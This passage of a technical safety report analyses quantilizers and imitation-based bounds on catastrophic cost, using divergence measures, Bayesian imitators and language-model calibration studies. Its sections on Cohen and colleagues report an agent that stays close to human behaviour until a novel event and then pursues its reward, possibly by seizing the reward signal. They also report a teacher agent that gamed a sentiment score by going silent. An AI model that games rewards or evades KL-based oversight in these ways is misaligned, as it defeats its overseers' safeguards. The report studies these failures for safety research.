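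Knowing the spread of costs also improves Taylor's original bound. If the imitator is perfect, Q(x) is at most γ(x)/q, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the quantilizer's expected cost is at most the root mean square cost divided by √q. If the root mean square cost is 0.2 and q is 0.01, this limit is 2, whereas knowing only that the mean cost is 0.1 gives a limit of 10. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a matching lower bound by constructing a case in which taking the best of N samples loses at least a constant times √N × ε, where ε is the reward model's root mean square error, until the loss reaches a maximum. With N = 1/q, this bound also scales as 1/√q. The imitation error term is still multiplied by 1/q, so it is larger than the improved term unless χ² is below about q.

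### A ratio bound with exceptions

Another way to relax the condition is to keep the ratio bound but allow it to fail on a small amount of probability. Suppose that for every set of actions A,

γ̂(A) ≤ M × γ(A) + δ.

Differential privacy has a relaxed version of the same form, with M = e^ε. The condition means that if we add up the imitator's excess over M times the human's probability, across all actions where there is an excess, the total is at most δ. The rest of the imitator's probability satisfies the ratio bound, and the excess can add at most δ × B to the expected cost. Dividing by q gives

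E_Q[c] ≤ (M × E_γ[c] + δ × B)/q.

Setting δ = 0 gives the transfer theorem, and when M = 1 the smallest possible δ is the total variation distance, so the inequality covers both ends of the first table.

The exceptions have to be extremely rare. Suppose M = 3, q = 0.01, B = 100 million and the human's expected cost is 0.1. Without exceptions, the cost bound is 30. A δ of one in a million adds 10,000 to it. At δ = q/B, which is one in ten billion here, the exceptions add 1, so they are negligible in absolute terms only if δ is far below q/B.

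Even so, allowing exceptions helps a lot with long plans. In the earlier example of 500 choices between two options, the exact ratio bound for whole plans was 145, but very few of the imitator's plans have a ratio close to that. With M = 4, the excess probability δ is below one in ten billion, and for the same B, q and human cost, the limit falls from 1,450 to about 41.

Rényi divergences of finite order have a similar advantage. Over the 500 choices, the order-11 divergence adds up to 0.27, while the infinite-order divergence is log 145, or 5.0. If x is now a whole plan that costs 100 million and has a human probability of one in a billion, the order-11 limit is about 84.

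### Costs that an efficient test can detect

We can also restrict the kind of cost instead of its size. In the online discussion of Taylor's 2015 proposal, a commenter suggested protecting only against cost functions that a system can compute efficiently and learn. Developers could then train the quantilizer and an adversarial cost function together. The commenter wanted a practical algorithm for cases where drawing 1/q samples is too slow, but the restriction also weakens the condition on the imitator.

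A test is a function that gives each action a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that for every test in some class of efficient tests, such as all neural networks of a certain size, the average over the human's actions and the average over the imitator's actions differ by at most ε. If the true cost is B times one of these tests, the imitator's expected cost is at most E_γ[c] + B × ε, so the quantilizer's is at most (E_γ[c] + B × ε)/q. This holds however complicated the utility function is, because the bound on the imitator's expected cost applies before the quantilizer uses the utility function to select actions.

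Here ε takes the place of total variation and can be much smaller. For the robot whose joint is 0.0001 away from the expert's setting, total variation is 1, but ε is close to zero if every test in the class changes only gradually with the joint's position.

The dense model theorem gives a stronger conclusion. Ben Green, Terence Tao and Tamar Ziegler developed it in number theory, where it helped to prove that the primes contain arbitrarily long evenly spaced sequences. Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues (2008), in *New Proofs of the Green-Tao-Ziegler Dense Model Theorem*, give a short proof. They start with a set R that efficient tests cannot tell from a larger set X, and a subset D that contains a fraction q of R. They show that X has a model of D with the same density q, and that the tests cannot tell D from the model except by an amount on the order of ε/q. (Strictly, the model may include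 some elements only fractionally.)

Here X is the human distribution, R is the imitator and D is the quantilizer's selected region. The original theorem compares R with a uniform choice from X, but the main argument also works for other distributions. It implies that some distribution P meets the human's caps, P(x) ≤ γ(x)/q for every action x, and that efficient tests can hardly distinguish the quantilizer from P. The same P works for every test in the class, for hidden benefits as well as costs.

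The proof uses a quantilizer. Suppose that for every distribution within the human's caps, some test could distinguish it from Q. By the min-max theorem of game theory, a single weighted average of tests would then distinguish Q from all of them. The distribution within the caps that scores highest on this averaged test is a quantilizer that selects from the human distribution and uses the test as its utility function. Q still scores higher, so above some threshold score Q must have more probability than this quantilizer, even though the quantilizer gives every action above the threshold its full cap of γ(x)/q. Since Q(x) is at most γ̂(x)/q, the imitator must have more probability than the human above that threshold. A test for scores above the threshold would therefore distinguish the imitator from the human, which the assumption rules out.

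The last step needs tests that can average other tests and apply a threshold to the result. Reingold and colleagues use products of the original tests instead, but then their ε has to be exponentially small. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) gives the version with a loss of ε/q. That version assumes that one class of tests cannot distinguish the imitator, and its conclusion applies to a different class. *Comparing computational entropies below majority* (2020) shows that the theorem can fail when the tests are too weak to take a majority vote.

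As with total variation, the error ε can grow by a factor of 1/q. If ε is 0.001 and q is 0.01, a harm that efficient tests can detect may be up to about 10 percentage points more likely than under P. A bound this loose is little use for a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under P.

A second suggestion from the same discussion comes closer to the ratio bound. One system, the imitator, chooses actions, and another bets at fixed odds that an action came from the imitator rather than from the human base distribution. If the bettor names a set A, wins 1 when the imitator's action falls in A, and loses M when the human's does, its expected gain is γ̂(A) − M × γ(A). If no efficient bettor can expect to gain more than δ, the approximate ratio bound holds for every set that an efficient test can recognize, and its cost limit holds for every cost equal to B times the output of such a test.

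The guarantee covers any harm that some network of the chosen size could detect, even if nobody has thought of it. But the tests take only the action as input, and some harmful actions would pass any feasible test. The guarantee gives no protection against these actions, which include a program with a well-hidden flaw and a long record of trades that encodes dangerous software.

### Which assumption fits catastrophic harm?

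Catastrophes arguably belong in the first row of the table. There is a limit to what people can lose, so the cost has some finite bound B. Every moment of the cost is then finite too, and all five rows apply.

Weaker conditions are hard to meet when B is large. Suppose the human causes a catastrophe one time in a billion and the designers want the imitator to cause it at most twice in a billion. A guarantee based on total variation alone requires a total variation of at most one billionth, and one based on chi-squared requires about the same. Reverse KL has to be even smaller, at about 0.4 billionths. Even the Rényi divergence of order 11 has to be below about 200 billionths. Only the limit at infinite order isn't tiny, since M = 2 gives log 2, or about 0.69. The apparently weaker measures therefore have to be so small that they enforce the ratio bound for the catastrophe anyway.

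The alternative is to treat catastrophic costs as heavy-tailed and assume only that their mean is finite. This better fits what designers can learn from experience. They may be able to make a rough estimate of the human's expected cost from accident records, but they can learn very little about the spread of costs that way. In the one-in-a-billion example, the mean cost is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 3,200. A record of a million actions would probably contain no disaster, and estimates of both based on that record would be close to zero.

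If an action can do only modest harm, and the designers enforce that limit outside the system, a bound on total variation or chi-squared divergence can give a useful guarantee. For rare catastrophes, they need the likelihood-ratio bound, and any exceptions to it must have a total probability far below q/B.

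## Do Bayesian imitators and language models meet the condition?

A Bayesian imitator is an obvious candidate for meeting the ratio bound, because Bayesian prediction is the standard ideal of learning from a record. It starts with a list of models of the human and gives each a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. After each recorded action, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. Its prediction is a mixture, the weighted average of the models' predictions.

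### What a Bayesian mixture guarantees

Suppose the human distribution γ is one of the candidates and has weight w. The other models can only add probability, so for every action x

γ̂(x) ≥ w × γ(x).

The human-to-imitator ratio is therefore at most 1/w, both for a single action and for a whole sequence of actions. If w is one in a million at the start, no record of the human's behaviour, however long, is more than a million times as likely under the human as under the imitator. Taking logs and averaging over the human's behaviour shows that the forward KL for the whole record is at most log 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats. Over a million actions, that is at most about 0.000014 nats per action, so the imitator is very accurate by this standard measure.

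But the inequality is a lower limit on the imitator's probabilities, which protects the system's usefulness and not the cost bound. It doesn't restrict where the other models put the remaining weight of 1 − w.

Suppose a careful clerk pays one invoice in a billion unchecked, and every invoice in the record is domestic. One candidate model matches the clerk exactly. A second model agrees with the first on domestic invoices but always pays foreign ones unchecked. Its prior weight is a thousandth of the first model's. Both models assign the same probabilities to everything in the record, so their weights stay at 1,000 to 1 however many domestic invoices the record contains. When the first foreign invoice arrives, the imitator pays it unchecked with probability about 0.001.

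The human-to-imitator ratio is at most 1.001 here, but the imitator-to-human ratio is about a million, as large as in the earlier one-in-a-billion example. One record of the clerk checking a foreign invoice would have eliminated the second model, but the system has to act on the first foreign invoice before any such record exists.

### Simple behaviour after a new event

Cohen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently open-minded Bayesian imitator always gives some weight to models like the clerk's second one, which may look contrived. These include models that pursue the agent's utility function very effectively.

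Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction. The candidates are all the models that a computer program can generate, and a program of n bits has prior weight 2^−n, so simpler models start with more weight. No computer can carry out the full calculation. The theorem concerns an event E that has not happened before, such as the first foreign invoice, and a policy π that achieves nearly the highest possible utility once E has happened. Let Δ be the number of bits needed to describe E, the utility function and the target level of utility, plus a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. Theorem 1 implies that there is such a policy π with

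KL(π‖γ̂) ≤ Δ × log 2

in nats. (The paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is also true.) The bound covers all the agent's remaining actions, and the human's own behaviour does not appear in it.

For the proof, take any program in the mixture and add an instruction to behave as before until E happens, then search for a policy that reaches the target utility and follow it. The new program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Since E has never happened, both programs have predicted the record equally well, so the ratio of their weights has not changed. Every program in the mixture has a modified version, so the modified versions hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. After E, they all follow π. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π gives it, and taking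 logs yields the theorem.

More training data helps only by using up the simple events. Cohen and colleagues show that, over time, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the arrival of a particular time step as the event, since some very large step numbers have short descriptions. That step may come long after the system has been switched off, which makes the result less alarming. Their comparison with self-driving cars is more persuasive, since developers have enormous datasets and still encounter unprecedented road conditions all the time.

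An agent with a limit on its total KL can also imitate the human until a suitable event occurs, adding almost no KL, and then use all the KL it is allowed. If the agent's reward is a simple sum and seizing control of the reward signal is the surest way to a high total, then according to the theorem, a moderate KL limit does not rule this out, even if no human in the record would ever do it.

### From a KL limit to a quantilizer

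Theorem 1 applies to agents with a KL limit, and extending it to quantilizers takes a further derivation. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its imitator is at most log(1/q), but a policy can meet that limit and still exceed the quantilizer's caps on the probabilities of single actions.

The proof shows that π's probability for each course of action is at most 2^Δ times the imitator's. Suppose the environment responds predictably and the quantilizer ranks whole courses of action from the moment E occurs. If q is at most 2^−Δ, then π stays within all the quantilizer's probability caps. A quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any distribution within its caps, so it does at least as well as π on the stated goal. This quantilizer is therefore dangerous if near-maximal utility is dangerous.

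For ordinary values of q, that condition cannot be met. At q = 0.01 it would require a Δ of at most 6.6 bits, and no program that searches for a policy is that short. The theorem still has a consequence for milder selection. If π always takes one particular course of action and that course ranks first, the imitator takes it with probability at least 2^−Δ, and the quantilizer with probability at least min(1, 2^−Δ/q). With Δ = 20 and q = 0.01, these probabilities are about one in a million and one in ten thousand. If the human would act this way one time in a billion, the imitator-to-human ratio is at least 950, and no amount of data lowers it as long as E remains unprecedented. The ratio is infinite if the human would never act this way.

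Selecting separately at every step uses up the bits much faster. A system that keeps the top eighth of its options ten times in a row can make a course of action 8^10, or 2^30, times as likely. It could follow a policy with Δ = 30 with certainty, provided those 30 bits are spread evenly over the ten steps.

### The teacher that fell silent

Solomonoff induction is far from any working system. Cohen and colleagues think it is relevant because training on log loss has the same objective as Bayesian prediction. They also cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that neural networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. They tested part of the argument on the base version of the open language model Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained only to predict text.

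The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by Mixtral, which was also the agent's base policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. A positive student is plausibly a sign of good teaching when the teacher talks as people normally do, but no one would want to maximize the student's positivity.

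Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual KL penalty but could not find a strength that worked. Once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, and with a larger penalty the agent never learned anything. They instead built a network that could not exceed a limit on total KL per conversation, and gradually raised the limit during training to either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

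With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then sent empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5 each. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several blank turns, Mixtral predicts more of them, so continuing the silence added almost no divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so more rewards. With 10 nats, the agent had too little divergence available to change the spacing and could not reliably get empty replies, but it used nearly all 10 nats to move in that direction, with moderate success.

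GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it favoured the first teacher in each pair, with 95% margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Pair of teachers | First is better | First is more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

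Doubling the conversation to 512 tokens, with the same total allowance, did not weaken the effect. Although the allowance per token had halved, empty turns were about as frequent as before with a total of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

They note that e^10 is about 22,000, and they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would have a real teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you". If that is right, an always-silent agent is more than 10 nats from the human distribution. Mixtral must therefore be overestimating silence when such an agent is within 10 nats of it.

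That figure is a judgement about teachers, not a measurement. The inference also assumes that the agent is always silent, whereas the 10-nat agent had only moderate success. An agent that is silent in half its conversations can stay within 10 nats of a human who is silent in one conversation in two billion. The 20-nat agent came much closer to complete silence, but even perfect silence at 20 nats would show only that Mixtral's probability of it is at least one in 485 million, and real teachers may well be silent that often. Mixtral was also trained on web text, which presumably includes broken transcripts and forms with blank lines, so its probability for silence could be about right for that data and still far too high for a teacher.

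Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a further gap. Their theory assumes that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe. The experiment doesn't test that assumption, because silence is simple and probably optimal for this reward, but it isn't simple because it is optimal. The experiment does support the claim that an agent can move a language model towards simple, unhuman behaviour while keeping the KL divergence small. The agents were not quantilizers, and the selection was strong, since a quantilizer with the same KL limits would have a q of one in 22,000 or one in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a cautious imitator that asks for help, which a later section examines.

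### Probability on implausible text

The experiment does not show how large the imitator-to-human ratio is in a language model. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor the studies that follow measured it for human actions, because nobody knows the human's probabilities. Those studies instead assume a form for the error, replace the human with a distribution that researchers can compute, or measure something related.

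A language model that samples freely sometimes produces nonsense, and developers commonly suppress it by cutting off the least likely words at each step. To explain why this helps, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, treat a model's distribution over the next word as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one:

γ̂ = λ × γ + (1 − λ) × (nearly uniform distribution),

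with λ close to 1. Log loss, with its heavy penalty for underestimates, encourages this kind of smoothing. Developers often train on each text only once, so every text is new to the model, and some probability on every word is a sensible precaution.

This smoothed model has the same one-sided guarantee as a Bayesian mixture. Suppose λ, the weight on the human distribution, is 0.99 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. The human-to-imitator ratio for each word is then at most about 1.01. But each word the human would never use there still has a probability of about one in five million, so its imitator-to-human ratio is infinite. About 63% of 100-word texts would contain at least one word drawn from the uniform part, and one such word can spoil the text that follows. When Hewitt and colleagues added uniform smoothing to a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four, its text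 turned to gibberish after the first stray word because the model had never seen the resulting phrase.

The mixture is an idealization, as Hewitt and colleagues say, but indirect evidence supports it. One automatic measure rates how closely generated text resembles human text, with higher scores meaning a closer resemblance. On this measure, the medium-sized GPT-2 (a model OpenAI released in 2019) scored 0.37 with free sampling and 0.92 with top-p, a common cut-off that keeps the most likely words until they cover a fraction p of the probability. The largest version scored 0.88 and 0.94. These scores show that free sampling produces text unlike a human's, but they don't measure how many times too likely any particular text is.

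A cut-off could also help a quantilizer, because it removes many actions whose probability the imitator overestimates. But it also spreads the removed probability over the remaining words. If the cut-off discards 5% of the probability at each step, and humans do use the discarded words, every remaining word becomes about 1.05 times as likely as it should be. Over 500 words, that factor can grow to about 10^11. Cut-offs commonly discard words that humans use. For example, after "Donald", GPT-2 with a 95% cut-off can only continue with "Trump".

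LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured the ratio with a neural network in place of the human. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and compared the probability each new model gave a sentence, γ̂(x), with the true probability, γ(x). Their error measure, log γ̂(x) − log γ(x), is the log of the imitator-to-human ratio.

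The new models underestimated the probability of most sentences that the language produced. This is partly a mathematical necessity, because the average error over the language's own sentences is minus the forward KL and so can't be positive. More informatively, the underestimation was worse for rarer sentences. After about five passes through the training data, the models had learned the probabilities of the training sentences almost perfectly but still underestimated those of unseen sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error at first, and then it levelled off. Errors also grew faster with sentence length than they would if each word contributed the average error, which makes the condition harder to meet because it has to hold for whole plans.

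Because probabilities sum to one, a model that underestimates some sentences must overestimate others. LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 successive edits to each of 500,000 sentences, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model's probabilities were about right after a few edits but too high after more, and they were also too high for random strings. The model could therefore underestimate a typical sentence of the artificial language and overestimate a garbled one that was equally rare.

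Overestimation is the direction of error that matters for cost, but the result is far from giving a value for M, because the published errors are averages over groups of sentences and M depends on the worst case. The quantilizer's selection would also tend to remove garbled text, unless the utility function is a neural network that gives some nonsense high scores. The overestimated texts that would matter most for a quantilizer are fluent, effective and harmful, and random edits rarely produce such texts.

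LeBrun and colleagues expect a network's output to be easier to learn than real language, particularly for another network of the same type. This suggests that the errors would be larger for human text. But GPT-2 is much smaller than the models of 2026, and neither study shows how the errors change at that scale.

### Imitators that are too certain

Some imitators have the opposite fault: they are too certain in unfamiliar situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a simulated robot hand. For each situation, the network gives a bell curve over movements. The curve should widen in situations unlike the demonstrations to reflect greater uncertainty, but its width collapsed almost to zero. The curve from a Gaussian process,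 a statistical method whose uncertainty grows away from its data, did widen.

Rudner and colleagues were concerned with unstable training, but the collapse also affects the ratio bound. Suppose the human's movements in a new situation follow a bell curve, and the imitator's curve has the same centre but is a hundredth as wide. The imitator's density at that centre is then 100 times the human's. If the imitator's curve is instead centred three of the human's standard deviations away, its density at its own centre is about 9,000 times the human's. An imitator can therefore fail the condition by spreading its probability over things the human would never do, as a Bayesian mixture does, or by concentrating it on a wrong guess.

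### What coverage measures

Recent theory explains much better how well language models meet the condition in the other direction. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) studies the "coverage profile", which in this report's terms is the probability, over the human's actions, that the human-to-imitator ratio is at least N. If it is 0.03 for N = 100, then 3% of the time the human takes an action that the imitator is at most 1/100 as likely to take as the human is.

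They prove that taking the best of N samples succeeds if and only if the profile is good. This matters for quantilizers because their practical version takes the best of 1/q samples.

A small forward KL implies reasonable coverage. For N of at least e, the profile is at most KL/log(N/e), so with a KL of 0.1, at most 2.8% of the human's actions can be a hundred times too rare. But coverage can be good even when forward KL is infinite. Suppose a clerk pays one invoice in 10,000 unchecked, and a record of 1,000 invoices contains no such payment. An imitator that copies the observed frequencies never pays unchecked, so its forward KL is infinite, but it misses only one in 10,000 of the clerk's actions.

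Chen and colleagues show that this holds generally for training on log loss, if the model class contains the true distribution. For simple classes, the uncovered fraction shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The general bound doesn't depend explicitly on the length of the text, and part of it also shrinks as N rises. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the forward KL of fully trained models grew in proportion to the length of the problem, but their coverage did not get worse. During training, coverage sometimes got worse even as KL kept improving, and for large N coverage predicted success better than KL did.

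Good coverage does not limit cost. The proof shows that a model with poor coverage fits the data badly, but it does not address actions absent from the data. Suppose an imitator copies the human perfectly half the time and follows a reckless policy the other half. The human-to-imitator probability ratio is never above 2, so the imitator's coverage is perfect for every N above 2. Chen and colleagues also propose a tournament that picks the training checkpoint with the best coverage against its rivals. This too would favour an imitator that rarely gives actions too little probability over one that rarely gives them too much.

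They caution that developers generally can't compute the coverage profile unless a model learns from another model whose probabilities are available. LeBrun and colleagues' artificial language is such a case.

Swapping the two distributions in the definition would give a quantity that can be used to limit cost. Let δ be the probability, over the imitator's actions, that the imitator-to-human ratio is at least N. The imitator's total excess over N times the human's probability is then at most δ, so the previous section's cost limit for a ratio bound with exceptions applies, with N in place of M. This is again a derivation. Chen and colleagues' training guarantees do not cover δ, but Foster and colleagues' guarantee on the Hellinger distance does limit it. An action with a ratio of at least 100 adds at least 0.81 × γ̂(x) to h², so δ is at most h²/0.81 for N = 100. In the earlier example with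 10,000 demonstrations, h² is at most 0.0034, so δ is at most 0.0042. If the highest possible cost is 100 million and q is 0.01, those exceptions add 42 million to the limit on the quantilizer's expected cost.

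## How much can a finite set of demonstrations certify?

Nobody can compute the probability that a human will take a given action, but demonstrations are samples from the human's action distribution. Designers can therefore use a long enough record to estimate the imitator-to-human probability ratio for actions the human takes often. But for the rare actions that matter most to the cost bound, a record of any realistic length barely constrains the ratio.

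### What an absent action reveals

If the human takes an action with probability p, the chance that N independent demonstrations never include it is (1 − p)^N. With a million demonstrations, that chance is 37% for a one-in-a-million action and 99.9% for a one-in-a-billion action. An action with a probability of three in a million would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. So if an action never appears in a million demonstrations, we can conclude, at the usual 95% confidence, only that its probability is below about three in a million. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take about three billion demonstrations without the action.

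The transfer theorem needs a lower limit on γ(x), because the ratio γ̂(x)/γ(x) is small only if γ(x) is not too small compared with γ̂(x). The absence of x from the demonstrations is no evidence of that. Suppose one clerk never pays an invoice unchecked, while an otherwise identical clerk and an imitator each do so one time in a billion. For unchecked payments, the ratio is infinite for the first clerk and 1 for the second. A million invoices from the second clerk will contain no unchecked payment 99.9% of the time, and will then look just like the first clerk's. Any test that uses a million invoices and approves the imitator for the second clerk 95% of the time must therefore approve it for the first at least 94.9% of the time.

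This assumes a million demonstrations in the same situation. Real records usually contain one demonstration for each of many different situations, so they provide far weaker evidence about any one situation.

An action's presence in the record is also less informative about its probability than it seems. If a human chooses uniformly among a billion different letters, nearly every letter in a record of a million choices appears exactly once. An imitator that copies the recorded frequencies gives each of those letters a probability of one in a million, while the human's probability is one in a billion. The ratio of the imitator's probability to the human's is therefore 1,000 for almost every letter the imitator can write.

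Research on differential privacy has established a general limit on estimating likelihood ratios from samples. A user who can run a company's privacy software but not inspect it may want to know the largest log ratio between its output distributions for two inputs. Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, prove that no method can estimate this quantity from samples for every pair of distributions, however large an error the user tolerates. This holds even if the number of samples has no fixed limit and the stopping point depends on the samples already drawn. For any such method, some distributions have their largest ratio at an output too rare to have appeared before sampling stops. Designers can compute the imitator's distribution, but the argument still works when only the human's is unknown.

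Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, reach the same conclusion about a tester who must accept or reject a claimed limit on the ratio. They also show that even with the help of an unverified description of the distributions, the number of samples the tester needs grows at least in proportion to 1/(βα²), where β is the smallest probability of any output and α is the tolerated error in the log ratio. If β is one in a billion and α is 0.1, that is on the order of 100 billion samples.

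The relaxed ratio bound allows exceptions, which makes testing possible without any description. But the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 10^47 ten-token texts are possible.

### What to do about unseen actions

Designers could give every unseen action a probability of zero. The imitator would then take only actions the human took in the record, which rules out the worst ratios. But it also couldn't propose a new plan or respond sensibly to a new situation, and, as the letters show, it may still overestimate the probability of the actions it copies.

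One could instead assume that human behaviour has some regular structure. Gorla and colleagues give a method for comparing two distributions when outputs lie on an interval and neither probability density changes too steeply. It divides the interval into narrow bins, counts the samples from each distribution in each bin, and reports the log of the largest ratio between the counts. In one test with a standard kind of noise, the method worked with about 400 times fewer samples than the theory requires.

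However, much of the guarantee comes from the assumption rather than the demonstrations. On an interval of length 1, the method requires the slopes of both densities to stay below 2. If the slopes are at most 1, both densities lie between 0.5 and 1.5 everywhere, so the designers know before collecting any samples that no ratio can exceed 3. The assumption also rules out very rare actions.

Gorla and colleagues also warn that a dishonest provider could fool their method with false claims about smoothness. Their check can expose some false claims but can't confirm true ones. Even without dishonesty, a human's behavior may well have sharp limits. Suppose a driver's steering follows a bell curve, except that the driver never turns the wheel more than five standard deviations from the usual position. A driver without that limit would have only a 0.6% chance of exceeding it even once in 10,000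 demonstrations, so the record can't reveal whether the limit exists. An imitator that fits an ordinary bell curve gives some probability to turns beyond the limit, where the driver's probability is zero, so the likelihood ratio there is infinite.

A third approach is Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed during the Second World War. It estimates the "missing mass", the total probability of all actions absent from the record, as the fraction of demonstrations whose action occurs exactly once in the record. If 300 of 10,000 recorded answers occur only once, the estimate is 3%. The reasoning is that an action recorded once would have been unseen if its one demonstration had been left out, so the fraction of such demonstrations estimates how often a new demonstration would contain an unseen action.

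By the same reasoning, the actions recorded exactly once have a total probability of about 2/N times the number of actions recorded twice. In the example of the billion letters, about 500 letters appear twice in the record of a million, so the letters that appear once have a total probability of about 0.001, or about one in a billion for each letter. This matches the true probability and corrects the copying imitator's thousandfold overestimate.

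Good–Turing works here because all the letters are equally likely. It gives the same probability to all actions with the same count, so a disastrous action that the human almost never takes gets the same estimate as a harmless one if both are missing from the record. Orlitsky and Suresh (2015), in *Competitive Distribution Estimation*, prove that Good–Turing comes close to the best estimator that must treat equal counts alike, but they measure closeness by KL divergence, which hardly changes when the estimate for one rare action is far off.

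Even the missing mass can be hard to estimate. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove that no estimator's relative error becomes small for every distribution as the record grows. Their proof starts with outcomes whose probabilities halve at each step, then splits each outcome after the first into two, one three times as likely as the other. It is unknown which of the two is more likely. Two such distributions can produce the same record but have missing masses that differ by a factor of 7/5.

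A factor of 7/5 would do little harm to a quantilizer's cost bound, and Good–Turing works for heavy-tailed distributions such as word frequencies. But Good–Turing estimates only the missing mass, which is the total probability of all unseen actions, and the cost bound depends on how the imitator divides that total among them. For long plans, even the total tells us almost nothing, because nearly every recorded plan occurs once and the estimate is close to 1.

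In *Always Good Turing*, Orlitsky, Santhanam and Zhang (2003) evaluate estimators by their attenuation, a criterion closer in form to the ratio bound. An estimator's attenuation is the largest per-symbol ratio between the probability that any distribution gives to a long sequence and the probability that the estimator gives to it. They show that some common estimators have infinite attenuation and that Good–Turing's is low but above 1. They then construct an estimator whose attenuation is exactly 1.

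Attenuation controls the human-to-imitator ratio. An estimator with low attenuation never gives a sequence far too little probability, but the criterion does not directly penalize giving some action too much. It is also much looser than it sounds, because it takes the nth root of the ratio for a sequence of n symbols. A ratio of e^1000 over a million symbols is only about 1.001 per symbol.

### Choosing among real human answers

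Designers can avoid estimating probabilities altogether by asking people. Suppose n people each propose an action in the given situation, and the system carries out the proposal with the highest utility. The system can take action x only if at least one person proposes it, which happens with probability at most nγ(x). No action therefore becomes more than n times as likely as it is for a human, and

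E[c] ≤ n × E_γ[c].

This is Taylor's bound with q = 1/n, but it also has a more direct proof. Since no cost is negative, the cost of the chosen proposal is at most the sum of the costs of all n proposals, and the expected value of that sum is n × E_γ[c]. The argument covers continuous actions, proposals that are not independent, and any rule for choosing among them, including one that exploits errors in the utility function.

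If the system chooses among 100 real human answers, the one-in-a-billion action that costs 100 million adds at most 10 to the expected cost. This holds even if the designers do not know that the action exists. However, each action the system takes requires 100 human attempts and can never be better than the best of them.

The bound also depends on who makes the proposals and under what conditions. Someone who knows that a machine will carry out only one of a hundred proposals may take less care than someone whose proposal will certainly go ahead. If one contributor in a hundred is malicious and knows the utility function, the system may choose that person's proposal most of the time. The theorem still holds, because the malicious proposals count towards the average human cost, but that average may be far higher than the designers think.

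### Averaging over the training data

Collecting new answers for every action is expensive, so designers would prefer to collect a record once and reuse it. The same argument gives a weaker guarantee for a reused record.

Let S be the training data, which depends on chance, and let γ̂_S be the imitator that results from training on S. Suppose that for every action x, the imitator's probability, averaged over all the training sets that might have been drawn, satisfies

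E_S[γ̂_S(x)] ≤ M × γ(x).

The steps of the transfer theorem then show that the quantilizer's expected cost, averaged over both training sets and actions, is at most (M/q) × E_γ[c]. This condition allows a particular imitator's ratio to be very large, or even infinite, if such imitators are rare enough.

An imitator that copies the frequencies in the record meets this condition with M = 1, because an action's average frequency in a random record equals its true probability. For the billion letters, this imitator gives each letter in its record a thousand times its true probability, but any given letter has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the record, so the letter's average estimate equals its true probability.

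Averaging reduces errors that depend on which demonstrations happen to be collected, but not errors that training produces every time. The imitator that adds one to every count overestimates the probability of unchecked payments about ten-thousandfold whichever 98 invoices the designers collect, so averaging does not lower its ratio. Nobody knows the averaged ratio for a neural network, because it depends on how the network generalizes to actions missing from its training data.

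Designers can get a little novelty without losing the guarantee, for example by having a robot copy a recorded movement and add a small random disturbance. The averaged imitator is then a slightly blurred version of the human distribution, so M stays near 1 wherever human behaviour changes gradually over the range of the disturbance. The guarantee fails again where behaviour changes abruptly. If people often stop just short of a table's edge but never go past it, the blurred movements sometimes will.

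The averaged guarantee is also weaker for the particular imitator that the designers have. If the average expected cost over training sets is at most 10, then by Markov's inequality at most 5% of training sets can lead to an expected cost above 200, but the designers cannot tell from the record whether theirs is one of them. Choosing among imitators weakens the guarantee further. If the designers train ten imitators and deploy the one with the highest utility, the bound on the average cost rises by a factor of up to ten.

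### One record, many actions

Reusing a trained imitator also makes its mistakes happen together. Suppose an imitator copies from a record of 10,000 human answers to one recurring situation, and a 0.01-quantilizer selects from the imitator a million times. Suppose also that the one-in-a-billion action x has the highest utility. Collecting 100 new human answers for each selection instead would take 100 million answers.

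| | One record for all actions | New answers for each action |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one disaster | 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| Number of disasters if any occur | about 10,000 | usually 1 |
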